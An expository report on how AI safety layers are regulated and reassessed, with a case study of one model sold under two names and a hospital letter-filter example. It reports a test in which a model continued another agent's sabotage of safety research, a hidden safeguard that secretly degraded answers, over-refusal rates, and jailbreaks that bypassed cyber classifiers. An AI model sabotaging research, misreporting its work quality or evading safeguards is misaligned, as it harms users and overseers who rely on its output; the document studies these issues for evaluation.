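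Many AI safety layers prevent harms of other kinds, such as insults, leaked addresses or legal trouble for the operator. A layer that blocks only these has no safety function in the legal sense. A layer that blocks dangerous medical advice does have one, but it must also be part of a regulated product. The pharmacy's website assistant is probably not such a product, unless the chain presents it as a tool for making medical decisions about individual patients, which could make it a medical device.

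Read literally, the rule can have the odd result that a guard model is high-risk but the assistant it guards isn't. Suppose the maker of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein, adds a chat assistant that explains the pump's menus to nurses. The assistant may not be a safety component, because its purpose is to assist users. The maker then adds a guard model to stop the assistant from suggesting dangerous settings. The guard's purpose is to prevent harm to patients, so it would be a high-risk AI system. The maker could argue that the assistant's failures would endanger patients too, but then both parts would be high-risk.

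Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* reports that a new Article 6(1a), which may exclude some borderline cases, will apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, with examples of safety functions. It extended the consultation to 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, so the draft may still change.

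A layer made up only of human-written rules, such as a list of blocked words, generally isn't an AI system under the Act, so it can't be a high-risk AI system by itself. Adding it to a high-risk AI system can still modify that system.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly to toys, radio equipment and medical devices, while cars, aircraft and trains follow their own safety laws, which are to incorporate similar requirements. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery into the second group, so a learned filter that stops an industrial robot from hitting people would fall mainly under the Machinery Regulation.

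That regulation has its own definition of a safety component, which CERRE describes as narrower in some respects. The component must not be necessary for the product to work, or the manufacturer must be able to replace it with a normal part. An added safety layer fits this definition well because the robot already worked without it.

### General-purpose models and the one-third threshold

A general-purpose model has no conformity certificate that changes could invalidate. But a company that builds on somebody else's model needs to know whether its changes make the company a "provider" of a model, which would bring documentation and copyright duties.

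Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that alters a model it didn't develop (a "downstream modifier") becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the modifier used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a fixed figure in its place. For a model with systemic risk, that figure is the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, a third of which is about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is the guidelines' own criterion of 10^23, a third of which is about 3.3 × 10^22.

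A common estimate for the computation needed to train a language model is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations, a third of which is 2.4 × 10^23.

Suppose a developer trains a LoRA safety adapter for this model on 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times. The adapter reads 30 million tokens in total. Even though the adapter is small, most of the computation comes from running the full base model on every example, so the formula still uses 8 billion parameters:

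6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^7) = 1.44 × 10^18

This is an overestimate, because the developer doesn't calculate updates for the frozen weights, yet it is only two millionths of the original training. The developer would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

The Act also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data. If a model with 70 billion parameters generated all 10 million tokens of the examples, at roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token, that would add 1.4 × 10^18 operations and double the total to about four millionths of the base model's training computation. No safety adapter described so far comes close to a third of that computation, and a separate guard model doesn't modify the base model.

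If a modifier crosses the threshold, Recital 109 limits its duties as a provider to the modification, so it can rely on the original developer's documentation and add its own information. If the original developer adds the layer, the guidelines treat the result as a later stage of the same model rather than a new one. The developer must keep its documentation up to date.

The rules above concern the model. A company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, for example by telling it to rank CVs, becomes the provider of a high-risk system however much computation it used. CERRE notes that the rules on substantial modification fit general-purpose systems badly, because these systems have no initial assessment to compare the new version with.

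### Cheap changes with large effects

A compute threshold can miss changes that take little computing power but matter a great deal. Aliev and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless tasks made their models much more likely to give harmful answers, and Arif and colleagues used a tiny learned prefix to change how a model answered. Neither change would normally make anyone a new provider under the Commission's indicator. But a company that used vast computing power to teach a model Estonian might become one, even if the model's risks stayed the same.

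The threshold has advantages, though. A company can calculate it before starting work, and two lawyers will usually get the same answer. It also spares thousands of small firms from duties designed for model developers. And it is only an indication, since the underlying legal test is based on generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, and Matthias Holweg, who teaches operations management at Oxford, propose a hybrid test in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. They would keep a compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", in which a team lists the intended and unintended effects of a change and checks whether the change creates or amplifies a risk. They class adapters and LoRA as fine-tuning, which they rank as deeper customisation than changing prompts or connecting a model to a company's documents.

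They also recommend failure mode and effects analysis, a method that engineers have long used in other industries. It ranks possible failures by how severe they are, how often they occur and how hard they are to detect. In the usual version, engineers score each factor from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. Suppose a safety adapter sometimes refuses to talk to suicidal users. A team might score this 9 for severity, 3 for frequency and 6 for difficulty of detection:

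9 × 3 × 6 = 162

An adapter that often adds an unnecessary warning to recipes might score 2 × 8 × 2 = 32. The refusals would rank first even though they are rarer. Both adapters get the same result under the compute threshold.

The hybrid test would catch more of the changes that matter, but it would be less predictable. Two teams could score the same failure differently, and a team that could become a regulated provider has a reason to score low. Regulators would need to see the reasoning behind the scores, as the FDA does when it reviews an impact assessment.

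Hacker and Holweg would have the original developer test the base model on standard benchmarks, and the company that adapts it test the result in the setting where people will use it. They also give a practical reason to keep an unmodified copy of the base model. If the adapted system produces something harmful, investigators can repeat the request on the base model. If the base model doesn't produce the harm, the customisation probably caused it. A frozen base makes this comparison easy, but investigators should run both versions many times because of the random variation described earlier.

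The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. Hacker and Holweg argue that the same test should decide who is a new provider under the AI Act and who is a new manufacturer under the directive. A modifier can escape liability under the directive by proving that the defect lies in a part its modification didn't affect. This defence is realistic for the maker of a guard model that passed an answer unchanged, but not for the maker of an adapter that altered every answer.

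### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Developers of models with systemic risk can sign a voluntary Code of Practice and use it to show how they meet their additional duties. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to send the AI Office a model report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable.

The Code offers some relief for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time, such as help with biological weapons. The earlier model must qualify as a safe reference model, generally because it has already been through the full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out. The signatory must also know enough about its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

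1. The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
3. No known difference between the models, including a difference in safeguards, is likely to increase the risk.

For a model that qualifies, the signatory doesn't have to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk.

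A frozen model with an added guard should easily meet these conditions if the original qualifies as the reference, because its capabilities are the same and its safeguards are stronger. If a developer instead releases the same weights with a weaker filter, the model fails the third condition even if its benchmark scores are identical. The Code therefore considers safeguards as well as weights, which matters when a developer offers one model with different sets of safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

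For the benchmark condition, testers should measure the base model's capabilities with the guard off and test the safeguards separately. If they leave the guard on, its refusals lower the scores, and a more capable model behind a strict guard could look no more dangerous than the reference model.

A signatory must update its model report if it has reason to think that the case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include:

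- a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer
- a material change in how people use the model or in the systems that contain it
- a serious incident or near miss
- new evidence that the earlier evaluations were inaccurate or no longer apply

If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before the changed model becomes available. It must also send an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

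Adding a guard that only blocks more attacks wouldn't normally undermine the case for accepting the risks, but removing a guard the report relied on probably would. A new jailbreak could also require an update, even if neither the model nor the guard has changed. This fills the gap, described earlier, in the Common Criteria procedure for minor changes.

### The United States and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough to require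 disclosures".

The developer therefore decides what counts as a substantial modification. One developer might include replacing a guard model, while another might count only changes to the weights. The report is only a disclosure, so the developer doesn't need anyone's approval for the change. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach after amendments in 2026.

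China regulates public services more than the models themselves. A company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company whose application directly calls a model that someone else has already filed can use a simpler registration with the regulator's local office, but it must display that model's name and filing number. If it fine-tunes the model first, it generally has to make its own filing.

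The Chinese rules are unusual in setting numerical limits on both too few and too many refusals. Under TC260-003, the technical requirements published in 2024, a service must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. Each set must contain at least 500 questions. If a service already refuses 15 of 500 permitted questions and a new filter blocks 12 more, the total is 27, or 5.4 per cent, and the service fails. Providers must also repeat their own security assessment after an important update or upgrade of the model.

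## What happened when one model was released with two sets of safeguards?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software, and Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights, but Fable has extra classifiers that block or redirect requests in high-risk fields. For each finding in the card, Anthropic therefore had to decide whether to test the model with the extra classifiers, without them, or both ways.

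### Where a flagged request goes

The new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). For cybersecurity, Anthropic uses the kind of cascade described earlier, with a probe as the first stage.

The handling of a flagged request depends on how the user reaches the model, according to the card's 11 June edition (Anthropic, 2026). On the website and in the apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the request, and the user sees a notice. The API, which other companies' programs use to call the model, blocks the request by default and gives a reason. Developers can write code to try another model or turn on an automatic fallback.

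Systems with the same weights and classifiers therefore fail in different ways, depending on how they handle a flagged request. Blocking the request is a failure only if the customer's question was innocent. If the request falls back to Opus, safety also depends on how Opus answers.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions in its early data involved no fallback. The rate differed greatly between users because Anthropic had arranged for Opus to handle most requests about biology and chemistry. A biologist would have met the fallback often, while a novelist might never have seen it.

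### Scores with and without the classifiers

Anthropic published some results for both versions, and for Opus 4.8:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| Harmful requests handled safely | 97.09% | 96.94% | 97.46% |
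| Harmless but sensitive requests refused | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.35% |

Only Terminal-Bench shows a clear gap between Fable and Mythos. In 20.9 per cent of Fable's attempts, the classifiers intervened and Opus finished the task. If Opus did as well on those tasks as on the whole benchmark, and Mythos's weights did as well on the rest, Fable's score would have been

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9 per cent

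The measured score was 2.6 points lower. Random variation may explain some of the difference. The flagged tasks may also have been unusually hard for Opus, or Opus may have struggled to continue work that another model had started. A developer can't reliably predict a combined system's score from its parts without knowing which tasks go to which model.

In the last two rows, the differences between Fable and Mythos are within the margins of error. The system prompt on Anthropic's website made more difference than the classifiers did. With it, Fable handled 98.51 per cent of harmful requests safely, but it refused 0.49 per cent of harmless ones, up from 0.01 per cent. These refusal rates are consistent with the fallback figures, because a flagged request that Opus answered presumably didn't count as refused.

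The card gives cybersecurity scores for Mythos but not for Fable. In one of the tests, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks and is scored on how many of 16 stages it reaches. Mythos averaged 10.75 stages and Opus 5.56. Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic concluded from results like this that Fable is nearly identical to Opus on cyber tasks.

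This is an inference, and its weak point is that the classifiers acted after an average of 27 turns, so Opus might have built on useful work by the stronger model. The launch announcement includes some evidence against this. When Anthropic set Fable to block requests instead of passing them to Opus, Fable made no progress on the cyber evaluations, though those tests didn't include attempts to evade the classifiers.

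### Which version did Anthropic test?

| Finding | What the testers used | How it applies to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming and computer use | Both versions | Measured |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Mythos 5 | Inferred to equal Opus 4.8's |
| Resistance of the cyber classifiers to jailbreaks | Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Partly measured, partly carried over |
| Chemical and biological ability | Mythos 5, and an earlier version trained without refusals | Carried over as the ability behind the classifiers |
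| Safety as an agent | Mythos 5 | Carried over |
| Alignment | Mythos 5, with a smaller set of tests on Fable 5 | Mostly carried over |

Some of this evidence comes from earlier versions of the model rather than the released weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested the cyber ability of early versions of Mythos and the alignment of a pre-release version. Expert trials on biological weapons also used an earlier version, which Anthropic considered representative.

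Anthropic also used evidence about the safety layer on one base model to assess it on another. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to get past the cyber safeguards on Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier as Fable and a probe trained on the same data but using Opus's own activations. Two attempts succeeded, each on a single task. A private competition on Fable itself received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. At the public competition's success rate, 2,000 attempts would produce 0.04 successes on average. Even if Fable's safeguards were ten times easier to break, there would be a two-thirds chance of no successes. The private competition therefore couldn't show that the two sets of safeguards were equally strong, and Anthropic acknowledges that they weren't identical.

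Other tests did use Fable. An automated attacker using Fable completed 5 per cent of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57 per cent using Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. One outside partner tried harmful single questions, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none. But within a few hours AISI's experts developed a new jailbreak that worked on single questions, and after about two more days they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They hadn't reliably completed a long attack when Fable went on sale, and their tests were still under way.

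### When does a finding about Mythos apply to Fable?

When Anthropic tests a model's alignment, it checks, among other things, whether the model deceives users, helps them do harm or takes reckless actions to finish a task. In the launch announcement, Anthropic reported that Mythos showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. It said Fable's alignment would be similar because Fable was the same underlying model.

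The card gives a better argument when it describes Fable's behaviour as generally "a mixture of the behavior of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8". Each answer comes from one of these two models, and Anthropic had tested both. If neither often deceives users, a system that switches between them probably won't either. This inference depends on the tests of Opus as well as the shared weights, so it would fail if Anthropic sent flagged requests to a model it hadn't assessed.

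Fable's behavior still can't be judged from the average scores of the two models, because the classifiers send Opus an unusual selection of requests. In about 440 automated investigations that tried to make Fable cooperate with misuse, more than half of the conversations fell back to Opus. Fable appeared less open to misuse than Opus or other recent models. But these tests covered only misuse and were shorter than the main alignment audit, which ran about 2,900 investigations on Mythos.

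A change of model partway through a task is harder to assess because Opus must continue from steps it didn't choose. In a related test, AISI gave models a record of an AI agent already sabotaging safety research. Mythos continued the sabotage in 14 per cent of cases and Opus 4.8 in 1 per cent. The Opus figure is encouraging for a handover, although the test covered only one kind of misconduct. The Mythos figure matters if the stronger model later resumes a conversation that has gone wrong.

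Anthropic ran its agent safety tests only on Mythos, so that the classifiers' interventions wouldn't obscure the model's own responses. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, calls this a methodological mistake because users need to know how Fable behaves in practice. He also wanted Anthropic to check whether the model acts differently when it is named Fable or knows about the classifiers. Tests of the bare model are necessary to learn what it does by itself, but they can't reveal a fault that occurs only when Opus takes over, such as when the system deletes files in order to replace them and then declines to write the replacement.

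### The safeguard that users couldn't see

The inference from Mythos to Fable was weaker in the original release, because one of Fable's safeguards worked differently. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. For these requests, according to the original wording preserved by software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model". Anthropic would instead limit the model's effectiveness, without telling the user, through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the last of which includes LoRA. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the measure would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

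After strong criticism, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. According to the card's changelog for 11 June, flagged requests about developing frontier models now go to an Opus model, as in the other three fields. Anthropic also removed a footnote about "the alignment properties of models with a prior version of these safeguards", which it said was no longer relevant. The changelog doesn't reproduce the footnote, so it is unclear what Anthropic had claimed or tested.

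What we can conclude from "the same underlying model" depends on the type of safety layer. With a visible fallback, each answer comes from either unmodified Mythos or Opus. Steering or an added adapter changes Mythos's calculation, even though the weights can stay the same, so the answer comes from a third variant that the tests of bare Mythos don't cover. Ong and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed that steering a model towards one behaviour often changes dozens of others.

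The card contains evidence that this problem was real. Early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos, which led to apparent distress. Anthropic responded by tracking signs of distress during development, and it says the launched safeguard didn't increase them. This check doesn't show whether the altered model remained honest about the quality of its work.

The footnote appeared in the card's assessment of whether Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. Anthropic's case relied partly on tests suggesting that Mythos was unlikely to do so. The hidden safeguard would have made the system less useful to those developers without their knowledge. A developer might have received poor code and reasonably assumed it was the best the model could do. Even perfect tests of Mythos's inclinations would not have shown that developer whether a safeguard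 had made the code worse.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* makes a related point about training. Under Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, Claude should help as well as it can or be open about falling short. The safeguard worked against that aim, but because it acted after training, inspecting the constitution or even the finished weights would not have revealed it.

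Mowshowitz points out that the hidden design had an advantage, because a visible fallback shows attackers exactly which requests trigger the classifier. They can then reword those requests until one gets through, so the developer has to block a wider range to compensate. Mowshowitz still judged the hidden version worse, because far more people would worry about secretly degraded answers than would ever receive one. The visible version is also much easier to assess, since outsiders can count how often the fallback is used and examine what the fallback model writes.

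### Why access stopped on 12 June

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

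Anthropic has published an account of the reason, but it is an interested party. The company at first understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had used prompts to make Fable identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

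Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, the bypass revealed a gap in the classifiers but did not give access to any of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it said the bypass only let through requests within that margin.

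Anthropic nevertheless changed the safeguards, working with the government to train a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and sends those requests to Opus. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming, though Anthropic didn't say by how much.

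The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again from 26 June. On 30 June, Anthropic announced in a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced that the department had lifted the export controls. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say whether the new classifier or these promises were formal conditions for lifting the controls.

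Anthropic reported no change to the underlying model and no new tests of its alignment or general ability. If the Amazon report prompted the order, as Anthropic believes, access to the model depended on the safety layer, and changing that layer helped restore access. Retesting only the safeguards was reasonable because the fault was in them. But the new classifier sends more programming work to Opus, so Fable's original programming scores may overstate the programming performance users got after 1 July.

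The dispute also exposed the lack of an agreed rule for when a jailbreak is serious enough to withdraw a model. Anthropic argued that recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied to every company, essentially halt new releases. It has proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what other available tools can do?
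- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first question. An assessor could use such a scale to decide whether to retest one classifier or withdraw the whole system. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models, so outsiders would need a way to check their scores.

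### Later versions, and a test without classifiers

The safeguards kept changing after Fable's return. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. A biology student who mostly received answers from Opus in June might mostly receive them from the stronger model in August, under the same product name. Anthropic had warned in the June card that it updates classifiers on a different schedule from models, and that some of Fable's results were a snapshot from early June.

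Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new cyber safeguards produce 60 per cent fewer false positives. Part of this improvement comes from a rule change that lets users ask Fable to find vulnerabilities, though not to develop ways of exploiting them. The figure therefore doesn't show how much better the classifier has become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

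In a review of the new card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mowshowitz reports that the model's cyber abilities have increased and that Anthropic has widened the classifiers' safety margin. Anthropic also now rates alignment risk as "low", up from "very low" in the corrected June card. Because both the abilities and the safeguards have changed since June, Anthropic can't carry findings over from Fable 5 on the ground that only the safety layer is new, but it can still compare Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1.

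Outside evaluators tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off, much as Anthropic tested Mythos. Such a test can show what the model is able to do, and what it tends to do, when the classifiers don't interfere. This is useful if attackers may get past the classifiers, or if the developer gives some customers a less restricted version.

A test with the classifiers off can't show how often the system on sale would do what the model did without them. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged more than 99 per cent of attempts, so someone who saw only Mythos's scores would badly overestimate what an ordinary Fable user could achieve. The test also can't show which attacks the classifiers miss or how many harmless requests they block. To find that out, evaluators have to repeat the tasks on the system as sold, have skilled people try to get past the classifiers, and include ordinary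 users' requests.

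## When is it enough to assess only the layer?

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft letters to patients' family doctors. A hospital doctor enters notes about a patient, the assistant writes a draft, and the doctor corrects and signs it. Before introducing the assistant, the hospital tested it on the notes of 3,000 past patients and made four findings:

- Accuracy: doctors judged 2,850 drafts, or 95 per cent, usable without an important correction.
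- Privacy: no draft contained another patient's details.
- Subgroups: the share of usable drafts was similar in every department.
- Response time: 95 per cent of drafts appeared within ten seconds.

The hospital now wants to add an output filter, a guard model that reads each finished draft and withholds any that contain dangerous advice, such as ten times the normal dose of a drug. When the filter withholds a draft, the doctor gets a blank template and writes the letter by hand. The base model stays frozen, and the hospital has to decide how much of the old assessment to repeat.

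### Test the filter, test everything, or follow the effects

The option that takes the least work is to test only the filter, on the principle that an unchanged component keeps its certificate. Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid note in *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse* that engineers in traditional industries commonly reuse tried and trusted components to make products safe. The principle is easier to defend for a frozen model than for a pump, because weights don't wear out. Given the same notes and settings, the model assigns every possible draft the same probability as before. Repeating the 3,000 tests would take doctors' time and produce only another sample of the same behaviour, while nobody has yet tested the filter.

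But Fenelon and colleagues say that software reuse is hard to justify, because programs interact in complex ways. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 and argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The MAX-8 version had important differences that pilots didn't know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

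At the other extreme, the hospital could treat safety as a property of the whole system in its setting, so that any change means assessing safety again. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this view of safety in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay on their site AI as Normal Technology. They give the example of a phishing email, which can be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm lies in the web page it links to, which the model has no access to, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. Similarly, the hospital's filter checks the draft without access to the patient's prescription chart, so it can't determine whether a plausible dose is the right one.

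Kroll and colleagues reach a similar view from the study of disasters. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because of how the components and the people around them interact. They count filters and guardrails as components, so on their view separate tests of the model and the filter wouldn't show that the letters are safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives less support for a full reassessment than its title suggests. They write mainly about misuse and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that studying models makes sense when the concern is people relying on flawed medical advice. Cullen's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. That helps a developer decide where to put a safeguard, but not whether an old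 test result still holds after someone adds one.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) draws a distinction that is more useful here. Upstream safety concerns the model apart from any application, such as whether it will explain how to make a bomb. Downstream safety concerns one use in one setting, such as a self-driving car on certain roads. The hospital's filter doesn't affect upstream findings about the base model, but it may affect downstream findings about the letters.

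The hospital could therefore match the reassessment to the effects of the change. In *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007) defended this approach for military aircraft on behalf of a group of avionics companies. The companies had found that certifying a change often cost about as much as the original certification, or more, because the cost depended on the size of the whole system. They wanted it to depend on the size and complexity of the change, which would also let them release improvements without saving them up for one large assessment.

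### Modular safety cases

To follow the effects of a change, the hospital needs a record of which findings depend on which parts of the system. A safety case can provide one. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. In its safety case, the hospital might claim that letters don't expose other patients' information, argue that the assistant sees only one patient's notes at a time, and cite the test of 3,000 drafts as evidence. In a modular safety case, each part of the system has its own argument, and engineers record how the arguments depend on one another.

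Fenn and colleagues built a modular safety case for an aircraft's mission computer, alongside the conventional one. They chose the boundaries between modules to contain the changes they expected. For each piece of software, they listed what it guarantees and what it depends on. One piece's guarantee can satisfy another's dependency, which links the pieces in a chain. After a change, engineers can follow the chain and reassess only the affected links.

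This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, defines a contract as an assumption paired with a guarantee. A run of the system satisfies the contract if the guarantee is true whenever the assumption is. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. If a separate service supplies valid information about the authorised limit (the assumption), the agent issues refunds only within that limit (the guarantee).

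The hospital's filter might have this contract:

- Assumptions: the filter receives the complete draft, in English. The doctor sees no text until the filter has finished. The model starts each draft afresh, without any earlier refusals in its input.
- Guarantee: within a second, the doctor gets either the draft exactly as the model wrote it or the blank template.

The accuracy argument depends on the words "exactly as the model wrote it". If a later version of the filter corrected doses itself, it would break the guarantee, and the hospital would have to reassess accuracy even though the base model was still frozen.

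A contract promises nothing when its assumption is false, and by the rules of logic such cases count as satisfying it. Suppose the filter's assumptions hold for 90 per cent of letters, and the guarantee holds for 99 per cent of those. The probability of satisfying the contract is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.991

or 99.1 per cent, but the tests support the guarantee for only 89.1 per cent of letters. The hospital therefore also has to check how often the assumptions hold.

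In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to splitting AI safety cases into components, such as a separate case for pretraining. They think splitting undermines a safety case's strength, which is evaluating the system as a whole. Fenn and colleagues' method partly answers this objection, because in many of their modules they claim only that a part keeps its guarantees. The claim that the system is safe depends on the combined argument, which somebody still has to check. Their trial didn't measure how much money the method saves, because the procedure for reassessing changes was still under development.

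A hospital would struggle to apply the method to a commercial model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that customers would benefit from a safety case for the base model on which they could build their own, but that frontier developers don't currently supply one. The nearest thing is a public safety case in which Google DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails. Without knowing what the assessed system includes, nobody can tell whether a new guardrail changes it.

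### Which findings can the filter affect?

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid divide the work after a change into a damage phase and a recovery phase. Engineers first mark every requirement, assumption and piece of evidence that the change challenges, and trace the claims that depend on them. Then they repair the argument, for example with new tests or a narrower claim. A repair can cause further damage, so they may have to repeat both phases several times.

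One method described in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) marks each part of the argument as "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". For the hospital's filter, the marks might be:

| Finding or assumption | Mark | Reason | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the drafts is accurate | Reuse | The filter doesn't change the wording | A program compares released drafts with the originals |
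| 95% of requests get a usable draft | Recheck | The filter may withhold good drafts | Run the filter on the 3,000 stored drafts |
| Drafts don't contain other patients' details | Reuse | The filter adds no text | The same comparison of drafts |
| Only approved servers receive patient data | Revise | The filter's server now receives every draft | Check storage, access and logs |
| Departments get similar results | Recheck | The filter may withhold more drafts in some departments | Count withheld drafts by department |
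| 95% of drafts appear within ten seconds | Recheck | The doctor has to wait for the filter | Time the system at the busiest hour |
| Doctors read drafts carefully before signing | Recheck | Doctors may rely on the filter | Plant errors and count how many the doctors catch |

The hospital can reuse the privacy finding because a layer that only passes or withholds drafts can't add a leak to them. The rows about servers and careful reading come from assumptions that the hospital hadn't listed among its findings. Kelly and McDermid warn that such assumptions are easy to miss. Their example is a buzzer in some British trains that sounds when a driver passes a danger signal. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking. The equipment would still work, but the safety case would depend on a false assumption.

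*Safety Case Maintenance*, a review of methods for tracing changes, finds that these methods mark more parts of the safety argument as affected than a change really affects. This leads to unnecessary tests but is safer than marking too few. In industry, people still do most of this tracing by hand.

Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to AI systems that change often. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a pattern for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports the claim with a formal update and rollback procedure, a comparison with the previous version, safety indicators that stay within preset limits, and a record of the approval. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a framework for autonomous systems in which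 updates and persistent alerts mark claims for re-analysis. Programs regenerate the evidence that is easy to produce, and people review the claims with the highest stakes.

### How many letters does the hospital need to test?

If a leak has probability p in each draft, the chance of finding none in n independent drafts is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate consistent with such a result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is approximately

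p = 3 / n

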